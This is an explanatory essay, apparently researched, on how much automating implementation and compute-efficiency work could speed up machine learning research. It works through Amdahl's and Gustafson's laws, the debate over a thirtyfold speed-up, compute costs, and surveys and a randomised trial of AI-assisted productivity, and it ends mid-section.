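# Could automating implementation and compute-efficiency work greatly speed up machine learning research?

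## What the question asks and how machine learning research is done

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Research in the field is largely experimental. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a new training method will work, so they build it, train a model with it and measure the result. Much of their effort goes into implementation (turning an idea into a correct, running experiment) and compute-efficiency work (getting the same result from less computation). AI systems now do parts of both well. The question is how much faster research would go if AI took over this work and people kept the rest, such as choosing what to try and judging what the results mean. The answer depends on what else research needs, mainly computing power for experiments and time for them to finish.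 It also matters to a larger dispute about whether AI that helps to build AI would cause a very rapid rise in capability.

### One project from idea to next experiment

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, gives a detailed account of the daily work, based on interviews with eight researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI. The interviews show how people divided their time before AI agents could reliably take over whole programming tasks. One of the example tasks Owen presented to them illustrates how a project proceeds. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word of a text to the others. Comparing every word with every other takes a lot of computation in long texts, and a researcher might suspect that comparing each word with only a chosen few ("sparse attention") would work nearly as well with less computation.

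Coming up with that idea takes labour and almost nothing else. Six of the eight participants stressed how much a project depends on this stage, though by their descriptions it takes little dedicated time. Experimental design also takes labour. Researchers decide which comparisons to keep, which existing model to modify, how large a model to test, and what score would count as success. These choices determine most of the computation the project will need later, because testing a small model takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to test a large one.

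Implementation takes many hours of people's time but only a little compute, for test runs. The researcher writes the new attention code, finds that it crashes or, worse, that it runs but gives wrong numbers, and debugs it. One of Owen's participants had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention alone. Another expected five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method, and estimated that debugging, broadly defined, takes up about 70% of coding time.

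During the run itself the researcher mostly waits, though somebody has to book the chips, watch for faults and restart failed jobs. Participants with small experiments barely mentioned this work, while one who organised larger jobs carefully tracked them in a spreadsheet. A laboratory with spare chips can train twenty variants side by side in the time of one, but extra chips shorten a single run only up to a point, because each training step starts from the result of the last. For this reason Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, treat labour, serial time and compute as three distinct inputs to research.

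Interpretation is also labour, and it is difficult because a bad score for the sparse model may mean that the idea is wrong or that the code contains a silent mistake. One of Owen's participants raised this worry about AI agents, since a researcher told by an agent that a method failed must decide whether to give up on the method or suspect the agent. Either conclusion leads to another experiment, and the cycle starts again. There are also smaller cycles within this one, because an odd result halfway through implementation needs its own hypothesis and test.

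Whether coding or running an experiment takes more time depends on the experiment's size. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews that the research organisation Forethought held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees said that small experiments mainly take coding time. They said that large experiments mainly take running time, and that bugs cause little delay because researchers usually run these experiments at small scale first. Faster implementation therefore helps most with experiments that use little compute.

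### Three meanings of compute efficiency

People use "compute efficiency" for three different achievements, and automating one of them need not bring the others.

Using chips more efficiently makes the same calculation finish sooner on the same hardware. Engineers do this by rewriting low-level code so that the processors spend less time idle or moving data. One of Owen's participants described reverse-engineering a chip's design to write faster code for it. The gains are limited because no chip can exceed its peak rate. One of Forethought's interviewees also thought that laboratories already optimise their chip use heavily, at least for large experiments.

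More efficient experiments answer the same research question with less computation. The sparse-attention researcher might test a smaller model, stop a hopeless run after an hour, or catch a bug before it wastes a week of chip time. But a small test can mislead, because some techniques fail in small models and work in large ones. Forethought's interviewees suggested training on human feedback as an example, since it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

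The remaining meaning is that a better training method or better data reaches the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI calls this software progress in a 2026 newsletter essay, and defines effective compute as physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a new method halves the compute required for a given capability, a laboratory with the same chips has twice the effective compute. The essay's best guess is that the compute required falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

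Better chip use and experiments that need less compute help a laboratory learn more from the hardware it has, while training methods that need less compute are a large part of what it is trying to learn. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* separates savings in arithmetic operations from gains in software and other sources. It finds that the savings in operations track the fall in running time well, and that the other gains look minor by comparison. Many small improvements may not add up to much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the innovations it tested gave small gains, which together came to less than tenfold and less than a tenth of the total improvement it extrapolates to the largest training runs of 2025. Most of that total came from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run. As Epoch AI points out, though, the paper extrapolates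 a long way from small models, across five orders of magnitude in compute.

### From faster engineers to faster AI

Claims about AI speeding up research often confuse three quantities. The engineering speed-up is how many times faster human engineers would have to work to match the benefit they get from AI. The software progress speed-up is how many times faster algorithms and training methods improve than they would without AI help. The overall progress speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities improve when growth in training compute and data is also counted. Each successive speed-up is smaller because it also depends on something that AI has not accelerated.

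METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked through the start of this chain using the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula from economics. If AI multiplies the output of code by M, coding takes a share β of researchers' time, and AI doesn't help with anything else, then researchers become M^β times as productive overall. For example, if AI multiplies code output by eight and researchers spend half their time coding, they become √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. METR also assumes that the extra code is as good as the old.

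Researchers are in turn only one input to software progress. The other, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, is compute for experiments. If, for illustration, labour and experiment compute carry equal weight in a formula of the same kind, and the stock of experiment compute stays the same, software improves about 1.7 times faster (the square root of 2.8). Forethought also assumes that software accounts for half of recent AI progress and additional compute for the other half. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, the overall speed-up is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.7, or roughly 1.3. Under these assumptions, an eightfold increase in code speeds up AI progress by about a third. Other weights would give other numbers, but with any reasonable set the overall speed-up is much smaller than the increase in code.

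### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

The bluntest way to express this shrinkage is a rule from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was defending fast single processors against machines that split a job among many. He observed that about 40% of a computer's instructions went on housekeeping, the management of data, which seemed to have to happen in sequence. Designers might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third, so housekeeping alone would hold the gain from parallel machines to between five and seven times. His paper contains no equation. In its usual form Amdahl's law reads:

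speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that an improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If implementation takes half of a project's time and AI makes it thirty times faster, then p = 0.5 and s = 30, the denominator is about 0.517, and the whole project goes about 1.9 times faster. Instant implementation would raise that only to 2. The boldest claim for fast implementation is that the whole project would go thirty times faster. That requires p to be at least 97% and implementation to take almost no time. At p = 97% and s = 30, the project goes 16 times faster.

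The overall speedup therefore depends heavily on p, and p varies. Forethought asked its interviewees to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, and to estimate how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone. Four gave figures, from 1.5 times to around ten times as fast, though one of them allowed for far more. If the copies' work is treated as nearly instantaneous, Amdahl's formula implies that labour took up between a third and nine tenths of the time in those projects. Implementation was only part of that labour, since the imaginary copies also did the planning and interpretation.

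Amdahl's formula is limited here because it assumes a fixed amount of work. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported simulations at Sandia National Laboratories that ran between 1,016 and 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors. Their sequential share was 0.4 to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula allows a gain of only 110 to 200 times. The gains were larger because people with a bigger machine refine the grid and add time steps, filling the same hours with a larger problem, while sequential steps such as loading the program take no longer than before. Gustafson, who credits his colleague E. Barsis with the alternative formula, puts the gain at (1 − p) + p × N, where N is the number of processors and p is now the parallel share of time on the new machine.

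Similarly, when implementation takes much less time, projects that nobody would have coded by hand become worth doing, and it makes sense to run a different research programme with many more small experiments. Suppose the researcher who spends half the day on implementation still does so after a thirtyfold speed-up, but now produces thirty times the output. Gustafson's formula gives 15.5 for this case, and Amdahl's gives 1.9. Amdahl's figure is how many times faster the researcher would finish the old list of experiments, while Gustafson's is how many times longer the new list would have taken by the old methods. Neither measures the gain in research, and much of the new list consists of experiments that were not worth the trouble before. The formula that METR used gives 5.5, because it assumes that extra code can make up for scarce thinking, with diminishing returns.

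Research may also scale less well than the Sandia simulations did. In those simulations, loading the program took the same time however fine the grid was. In research, running thirty times as many experiments produces thirty times as many results for somebody to interpret, and it requires chips that faster coding does not supply. Gustafson's reply shows that a fixed share of slow work need not cap the gain at two, but it does not show that a gain of fifteen is achievable.

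### Fast takeoff as a separate question

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI within months or a year or so. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, the host described it to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt as human-level systems leading quickly to tens of billions of superintelligences, each more competent than the top human experts in every field. Many arguments for a fast takeoff rely on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves AI software without more hardware, and each improved AI does the next round of research faster or better.

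How much would research speed up if AI automated only implementation and compute-efficiency work? Would the remaining bottlenecks make a fast takeoff unlikely? These questions can have different answers, though debates often treat them as one. While people still choose the experiments, human judgement limits the pace. That limit goes away if AI later acquires good judgement, but a shortage of chips or a three-month training run would still slow research. A small gain from automated coding is therefore weak evidence against a takeoff that would begin at a later stage. A large gain would also be weak evidence for a takeoff, because a one-time increase in speed, whatever its size, does not show that each advance will speed up the next.

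The AI Futures Project has revised its views on the two points separately. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier models had, in significant part because the forecasters now expected smaller speed-ups before that point. In a 2026 update, they lowered their estimate of the chance of very fast takeoffs because a laboratory has to train a model before it can benefit from most software improvements, and training takes time however quickly somebody writes the code.

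## The claim that fast implementation alone could speed up research thirty times

The thirtyfold figure comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who describes himself as chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In an early 2024 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, he suggested that machine learning research could plausibly go about thirty times faster if turning a high-level idea into an implemented experiment became extremely fast and cheap. People would still supply the ideas. For research and development in general, he thought a thirtyfold speed-up probably required AI that also came up with ideas, wrote explanations and planned the next steps. He made an exception for machine learning because implementing its experiments correctly is so hard.

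Greenblatt's idea of implementation includes understanding each idea and weighing trade-offs in testing it, so the AI would also take over some of what researchers now call experimental design. He expected the AI to think perhaps 5 to 100 times faster than a person, with perhaps 5 to 100 copies running at once. The broader role helps his claim, because Amdahl's law limits the gain less when the AI does more of the project, but it also means that "implementation alone" covers more work than the phrase suggests.

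### Whether compute would run out first

Another participant, who became his main critic, asked why compute would not become the limit well before research reached thirty times its present speed. Running thirty times as many experiments of the usual kind takes thirty times the chips. Greenblatt answered that labour can often replace compute. Researchers can try an idea on small models first, then use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training compute, to predict how a large model would perform. He doubted that any compute shortage would be too severe to overcome with twice the labour or half the speed. He added that a world with AI this capable would probably have a great deal of compute anyway.

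The critic agreed that small tests help but would have been surprised if they helped that much. Human researchers already start small, so the AI would have to find a further thirtyfold saving, though better use of the chips could count towards it. The critic thought Greenblatt's best argument was that the compute needed for research rises much more slowly than the square of model size. The square arises because developers usually train a language model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on about ten times as much text, which takes about a hundred times the compute. If most research needed only fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished model, that compute might rise far more slowly. But the critic asked why, in that case, companies keep training bigger models instead of putting everything into fine-tuning the best one they have.

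Greenblatt had imagined researchers doing a fairly small amount of fine-tuning on the largest models, and full training runs only on much smaller ones, about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Those runs would be cheap for a company able to train something like a GPT-6. He accepted that this assumed costs far below the square, and said it was "certainly not obvious" that research could advance fast enough on so little compute.

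A thirtyfold saving is easier to reach if compute rises with the square of model size, because the test model then needs to be only about five and a half times smaller. But researchers already choose the smallest model they trust, and nobody in the exchange had evidence that results from still smaller ones would hold up. Thirty also looks high compared with the results of a formal model in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. One setting of that model's main parameter caps software progress at about thirty times today's pace, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers.

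Running the AI implementers would also take chips. Greenblatt expected plenty of capacity for this, because a company with enough compute to train a huge model has enough to run a huge number of copies afterwards. As a rule of thumb, training a model on a token (a word or fragment of a word) takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, so the chips that trained a model on ten trillion tokens could in principle generate thirty trillion in the same time. The critic treated this as a side issue and would have raised the other objections even if running the AI took no compute, but thought the implementers might take a significant share of the compute even at a billion tokens a second. A model that writes tests, debugs, starts again and produces many versions to pick the best uses far more tokens than one that writes a finished change to a program in one pass.

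Plentiful computing capacity also looks less certain now than it did in that exchange. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that demand for AI output is between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and growing about tenfold a year. It concludes that supply could plausibly fall behind soon, if it has not already. The estimate is very rough, but it suggests that a laboratory's coding agents will compete for chips with paying customers as well as with experiments.

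### A paper in six days

The critic estimates that a paper's worth of progress took about six months. Going thirty times faster means finishing in six days, which makes waiting for results a serious problem. Suppose a project needs twenty experiments, each depending on the last. Six months allows nine days for each, but six days allows only about seven hours, including the time somebody needs to read the result and decide what to do next. The shorter schedule also weakens Greenblatt's answer about compute. Trying an idea on a small model before a larger one saves chips but adds another round of waiting, which matters far more in a six-day project than in a six-month one.

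Greenblatt replied that one researcher could run several projects at once. Four projects, each going eight times faster, would give thirty-two times the output. Each project would still have more than three weeks, and each of its twenty experiments about 27 hours, enough for an overnight run. The critic had already considered five projects of thirty days each, and doubted that most researchers could manage them or would have much time to learn. Greenblatt said he already did a moderate amount of this kind of parallel work. The critic asked whether he meant taking responsibility for each project's entire design, from choosing the algorithm and the measures of success to knowing the related work and interpreting the results.

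Running projects side by side solves much of the waiting problem but divides the researcher's attention. Fully automated researchers would not have this difficulty. As the critic pointed out, a company could run thirty times as many of them, let each spend six months on a paper, and still produce thirty times as many papers. Waiting is such a problem in Greenblatt's version because the same few people have to direct everything.

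Some evidence of the problem appears at much smaller speed-ups. In a thread in *All of Daniel Kokotajlo's Comments + Replies*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt passed on a report from someone who wrote code three times faster with AI and found that waiting for experiments had become the bottleneck. This is a single second-hand report, but it fits what the critic expected.

The critic also doubted that people could think of an idea worth a paper every six days, or follow the literature closely enough to avoid repeating others' work, even with AI tools to help them read. Greenblatt noted that several people often work on one paper, so a team might divide its work differently once AI did the coding. He did not think this would matter much, because most of those people do not supply the ideas now. Without coding to do, they would have more time to think, and some might have good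 ideas, but he did not rely on that.

The discussion made him think it less plausible that research could go thirty times faster while people supplied all the high-level ideas. He thought the prospects were considerably better if AI also helped with the ideas.

### The device that returns results after N minutes

The critic then proposed a thought experiment about a device that takes moderately detailed instructions for an experiment and returns the result N minutes later. It can run any number of experiments at once, as long as they do not use too much compute. With this device, could you get as much done in one working day as four copies of yourself would in a week without it? And could you keep doing so for months, after the easy discoveries had run out?

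Four people working five days put in twenty days of work, so the device would have to make its user twenty times as productive, somewhat short of the original thirty. After writing the example out, the critic found such a speed-up more plausible, at least for small N, but still quite hard at N = 60. Greenblatt thought he could probably do it for realistic values of N. He assumed that the device would understand him about as well as a colleague who had worked with him for a few weeks and read his posts, would ask when an instruction was unclear, and would make small changes, such as redrawing a graph, more quickly. He mainly worried about running out of ideas, because the four copies would have more time to think. The critic guessed, with hardly any thought, that a realistic N was anywhere from 15 minutes to a day. Writing and launching the code would take five minutes to an hour of that,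 and at the long end most of the delay would be the experiment itself.

If each of the four copies completes one experiment a day, an invented but plausible rate, their week yields twenty experiments in four chains of five. To match them in eight hours, the user of the device can spend 24 minutes on each experiment. At N = 60, the user can do this by giving 24 minutes to each of four lines of work in turn, because the first result is back before the fourth set of instructions is finished. Delays of up to 72 minutes would not hold the user up. At N = one day, each line of work advances only once a day, so the user has the harder task of keeping about twenty going instead of four.

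Thinking time is much tighter. Each copy had a full day for each experiment, which left four hours for design and interpretation if implementation took half the day. The user of the device has 24 minutes. The user can match the copies only if design and interpretation now take about 5% of a researcher's time, or if extra experiments can make up for less thought. Sometimes they can, as when a researcher who would have spent a morning working out which of forty settings to try instead tries all forty. Extra experiments help less in deciding which problem deserves the next month, and Greenblatt's worry about running out of ideas concerns this kind of decision.

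The device also doesn't solve the compute problem, because it is assumed to run any number of experiments at once. Greenblatt's "probably" is therefore a judgement that one person could direct that much research, and the laboratory would still need enough chips to run it. He was also estimating his own abilities, and nobody had tested that estimate.

### Fast, cheap junior staff

About a year later, a commenter made a more modest claim in response to *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI*, a post by the software engineer snewman. In the post's slow scenario, AI only doubles the speed of the people looking for new breakthroughs, because it helps with only part of their work. The commenter proposed instead that AI could raise the labour input to research tenfold, which would benefit a company as much as if its researchers worked ten times faster. The commenter gave this about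 a 20% chance of happening at an AI company by January 2027.

This claim is only about labour and leaves open how much faster algorithms would improve. The proponent thought it plausible, though somewhat unlikely, that compute was so scarce that even a great increase in labour would hardly speed up algorithmic progress. Greenblatt's thirtyfold figure was for the speed of research itself, so it could be far too high even if labour rose tenfold.

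The proponent asked readers to imagine nearly free junior staff who work ten times as fast, at all hours, in as many copies as anyone wants. The word "junior" was misleading, because the proponent meant engineers at least as good as a typical hire at an AI company, though they might lack context or taste. They would run more experiments and also make experiments easier to run and less compute-intensive.

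A senior developer in the discussion objected that managing such staff would use up the gain. The developer had sometimes found it more work to explain a task to a junior colleague than to do it, and the teams the developer had led as sole technical lead had been at most about five times as productive as the developer alone. The proponent had had similar experiences but thought people would put up with more trouble for staff this fast. A company could also train one AI for a month, which at ten times human speed amounts to ten months of experience, and then copy it. Managers would then not have to explain the company's code and habits to each new copy, though they would still have to explain each new project and judge the results.

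### How much of the labour is engineering

Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, opposed the claim most persistently. He began by arguing that compute limits experiments and that most of the value comes from large ones. He quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that 95% of progress comes from running big experiments quickly. Another reader pointed out that the remark dated from 2017 and asked whether Sutskever still believed it.

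Ruthenis also argued that improvements found in small models often fail in large ones, and that even a good improvement may not fit with the rest of the system. For example, one improvement might need the model's internal data in a particular format, while another saves time by always keeping that data in a different format. Somebody who understands the whole system then has to drop one or find a way to combine them. A commenter replied that studies comparing old and new algorithms find the new ones better in both small and large models. Ruthenis accepted a narrower version of his own claim, that the size of the benefit may change so much with scale that small tests rank ideas poorly. The two scale-dependent changes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* partly support this.

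When the proponent explained that the claim concerned labour alone, Ruthenis agreed that this was a different claim but rejected it too. He divided the labour into routine engineering, harder systems design, new ideas, and senior researchers' decisions about which ideas to pursue. He argued that faster engineering helps senior researchers only by bringing them results sooner, because they still have to think, talk to one another and choose at human speed. He could believe that AI would double the productivity of labour, but not that it would increase it tenfold. The proponent thought that engineering was most of the labour, that many people had good enough research taste, and that fast execution mattered at least as much as taste.

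Ruthenis's twofold gain is about what Amdahl's law gives if engineering is half of the labour. Another commenter similarly calculated that if employees spend half their time coding and half waiting for training runs, coding ten times faster raises their output by only about 80%. The proponent answered that a company with such fast engineers would reorganise its work so that they waited less. A participant imagined two equally good lines of research, with half the researchers on each, and AI that speeds up the first thirtyfold but is useless for the second. If the researchers stay where they are and the company needs both lines to advance in step, the gain is just under twofold. If either line will do, everyone can move to the first, and the gain could exceed tenfold, depending on how quickly that line runs out of good results.

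The size of the speedup depends a great deal on how far research can shift towards whatever AI does well, and Ruthenis's model leaves little room for such a shift. Some shift seems likely, because many small improvements to training are interchangeable. The decision to commit a company's largest run to one method is harder to replace. Ruthenis and the proponent agreed that they differed on whether more scaling of existing methods could automate most engineering at AI companies, and on whether cheap and very fast engineering would then greatly increase the labour input. Faster progress in AI coding since early 2025 is relevant mainly to the first question.

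### Why laboratories have not simply hired more engineers

Ruthenis made another argument, which requires no knowledge of how research works. AI companies have so much money that if a lack of engineers were holding them back, they would have hired enough to fix it. They can also use the published work of academic and open-source researchers, who already try out many ideas. Since the companies have not hired without limit, Ruthenis concluded that they cannot be short of engineering time.

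The proponent replied that companies would gladly hire good engineers who cost almost nothing, work ten times as fast and never stop, but no such engineers are available. This is a good reply, because hiring decisions only show what one more engineer is worth at a human salary and pace. If a chain of debugging steps takes one engineer two weeks and each step depends on the one before, an engineer working ten times as fast could finish it in a day, but ten ordinary engineers could not. The high pay of good engineers at AI companies also suggests that their work is still worth a lot to their employers.

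Ruthenis's argument is still some evidence against claims that rest only on the number of workers. If a company could afford twice as many engineers of its usual quality and chooses not to hire them, it presumably expects the extra ones to add little, and thousands of AI copies working at human speed might add little too. The case for a tenfold rise in labour therefore has to rest mostly on the AIs' speed and low cost.

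### What the staff would cost and what their experiments would cost

Ruthenis also suggested that AI engineers might not be worth using because they take up chips that could run experiments. The proponent answered with an estimate at early 2025 prices. Running fifty copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about 400,000 dollars a year, comparable to one engineer's salary, if each copy produced 70 tokens a second for a quarter of the time at 15 dollars per million tokens. The estimate leaves out the cost of the text the models read, which is lower per token, and it does not show that fifty copies could do the work of even one good engineer.

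Another commenter asked what would happen if the company spent the same amount again on chips for the fifty copies. Each copy would get 8,000 dollars a year, enough to rent about one high-end chip during the 18 hours a day it spent waiting for results. The commenter thought it far from clear that fifty unreliable researchers with one chip apiece would discover more than a few excellent ones with tens of thousands of chips. The proponent expected companies to spend at least five times as much on experiments as on running the AI. For comparison, the proponent said that a researcher with constant use of 2,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, costs about 35 million dollars a year in computing at 2 dollars per GPU per hour.

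By that figure, the fifty copies would add only about 1% to the bill, which answers Ruthenis's point about the cost of AI staff. It also means a company would save little by making labour free. If the researcher works ten times faster and each experiment uses as much compute as before, the chips cost 350 million dollars a year. At thirty times the speed, they cost more than a billion dollars a year for that one researcher. Work that uses only a few chips avoids most of this expense. For a researcher who needs 2,000 chips, a thirtyfold speed-up is affordable only if the AI also makes each experiment far cheaper.

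## What automated implementation changes in research

Automated implementation helps most with work that needs few chips, such as small experiments, research tools and debugging, where it can greatly shorten the wait for a first result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's AI, access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

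This job suited an AI because the search was tedious and each guess was quick to test, since a job either crashed or ran. Saving an engineer two days was only part of the gain, because crashed jobs produce no results. Companies tend to publish their successes, though, so this example may not be typical.

### Fewer bugs, more projects and harder designs

Bugs that don't crash a program can do more harm than those that do. One researcher whom Owen interviewed in 2024 said that help with code that raises no error but gives mathematically wrong results would be far more useful. Such a bug can waste a whole run or lead a researcher to drop a good idea. AI can lower the risk by writing tests that a busy researcher would skip, and by comparing new code with a slower version known to be correct. Claude now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. When Anthropic tried this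 check on old changes, it found that Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

AI also adds bugs of its own. Another of Owen's participants complained that AI-generated code caused errors that took time to track down. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Anthropic also found that debugging's share of sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, fell by nearly half over seven months. That could mean fewer bugs, but people were also using the agent for more kinds of work, which would lower the share by itself. Neither finding covers wasted experimental runs, which matter most for research.

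A researcher who hands a job to an agent can work on another project while it runs. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Staff also take on work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Since the company would not have spent four years on the problem, the benefit is the value of having fewer errors, which may be much less than the value of four years of an engineer's labour.

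Automating implementation can also change which experiments researchers consider. A laboratory may pass over a promising model design because making it run efficiently would take a team months, or keep to one type of chip because supporting another is too much work. Greenblatt, who had earlier suggested the thirtyfold speed-up, argued in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026; SWE stands for software engineering) that AI could make such designs and mixed collections of chips more practical. Such a design could be worth more than many hours saved on familiar experiments, though somebody still has to recognise that it is promising.

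### How much of researchers' time was at stake in 2024

Owen's interviews also give a rough idea of how much work implementation took up. He asked his eight participants how much it would matter if an AI could do two kinds of task unaided: the sparse-attention experiment, and fixing a bug in which parallel operations on a chip interfere with one another.

Six of the eight participants expected a substantial effect from automating implementation, compute-efficiency work, or both. Owen concluded from their descriptions that this might automate half or more of their working hours. One participant estimated the share at 60% for well-defined experiments. Three saw little benefit there, and one of them thought the AI would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

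By Amdahl's law, removing 60% of the hours makes the work at most two and a half times as fast. Saving three days in a three-month project speeds it up by about 5%. These figures rest on participants' rough guesses about their own jobs, which differed a good deal. More senior participants spent less time on engineering because they managed other people who did it. One participant warned that the effect on research could be much larger or smaller than you would expect from the share of hours.

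Owen noticed that the two participants most pessimistic about automation doubted that AI able to do his two tasks would help much. They did not necessarily expect weaker AI than the others did. One of them argued that researchers doing something new need to write the code themselves, because they then see every decision it involves and can trace later problems back to those decisions. On this view, implementation is partly a way of thinking, and a researcher who skips it will have more trouble interpreting the results. An Anthropic employee later described a similar problem, realising on days when everything breaks that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The objection is much weaker for the tenth variant of a known method than for an unfamiliar one.

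When Owen asked for predictions for the next five years, two participants expected agents that could implement and run experiments from a description in plain language. Another called a 20 to 50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper bound. Less than two years later, Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. If that is right, the two optimists were closer about what AI would be able to do, but how much this would speed up research is still uncertain.

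### Software tasks that an AI can check for itself

In an April 2026 post, Greenblatt explains why AI had become so much better at some programming than at research as a whole. He focuses on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. On these tasks, an AI can first write a set of tests and then revise its program until it passes them. The AI can keep working for a very long time because a bad decision usually makes a test fail, and the AI can then correct it. Several AIs can write tests independently so that a mistake in one set does not ruin the project.

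The loop works only if good tests are fairly easy to write and take little time and compute to run, and if the program can be improved a piece at a time. Greenblatt thinks it works less well for programs built around difficult algorithms, or for systems in which many processes run at once, because somebody has to think through the whole design in advance. Easy checking also helps in training, since AI companies can train their models on any task that a computer can mark.

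He estimated that, on 1 March 2026, publicly available models could do half of such tasks that would take a person somewhere between a month and several years. This assumes a good set-up and a computing budget about equal to what a person would cost. He thought the tasks would have to be far shorter for the models to do 90% of them, mostly because some long projects are much harder for the models than others.

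Greenblatt estimated that the task length at which AI succeeds half the time was about twenty times longer for easily checked software projects than for METR's standard set of tasks. He had previously expected a gap of only about four times. For tasks picked at random inside AI companies, the length was two or three times shorter than for METR's set. His figures imply that AI can handle easily checked software projects about forty to sixty times longer than the ordinary tasks it can handle inside an AI company. An impressive program that an AI wrote alone is therefore a poor guide to how much of a company's daily work AI can do.

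Greenblatt based the estimate partly on his own trials. He gave a team of agents two software projects that he thought would take people three to thirty years of labour, with instructions he wrote in an hour or two. The agents completed what he judged to be three to twelve months of useful work on them. The code was poor, and he had to prompt the agents to continue when they stopped too early. He kept the exact tasks secret, so outsiders cannot check his figures, but he also cites a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) that Claude wrote almost entirely alone.

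#### Which parts of AI research qualify

Some implementation work in AI research fits Greenblatt's description well. Given a precise specification, an AI can write a fast version of an experiment and check it at small scale against a slow version known to be correct. It can also build research tools whose purpose is clear and run experiments that need little compute, such as trying different prompts or software around a finished model when a good test already exists.

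Building the artificial practice environments in which companies train models fits the class only partly. AI can build many of them quickly, but it is hard to tell whether each one is sound, and Greenblatt is unsure how much harm it would do if a large share were flawed. Improving the code of a full-size training run usually falls outside the class. Confirming that such a change works may require an expensive run, and some changes that save time also alter what the model learns.

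Greenblatt concluded that by default even very high performance on this class of tasks would bring only a moderate speed-up, because companies would quickly hit another limit. Most machine learning research at AI companies either takes a lot of resources to check or needs judgement to choose the idea, set up the experiment or interpret the result. In one of his trials, agents tried to improve something in AI research that experts had already optimised well. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, had trouble choosing promising ideas and were often idle while waiting for runs to finish.

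This is consistent with his thirtyfold figure of 2024, which assumed AI that could implement almost any research idea, because in 2026 he was describing what existing AI did best. He also thought the gain might be more than moderate, partly because companies might rearrange research so that more of it is easy to check. In addition, as he understood it, much current progress comes from fairly dull research, in which very fast engineers with mediocre research taste would help a great deal. He thought AI with somewhat better taste might work like such engineers, spending months on a project while people supplied the ideas and some of the judgement.

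### What a rising share of AI-written code measures

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The wider count may be more relevant to research, because experimental code is often never merged.

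Neither share measures speed. If Claude writes four fifths of the lines but an engineer spends as long as before deciding what to ask for and checking the answer, the work goes no faster. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code takes less effort to produce, people produce more of it, including code they need less.

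In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with its newest model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, so it excluded extra work done because AI had made it easier. These employees know frontier research firsthand, but Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

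Between February and April, METR (2026) asked similar questions of 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of some data. Building the display by hand might have taken days, so the time saved looks large, but the display may hardly matter to the project.

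Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. Its own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly programmers had misjudged their speed in an earlier METR experiment.

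### Testing programmers' estimates

That experiment was a randomised trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on mature, public projects averaging over a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

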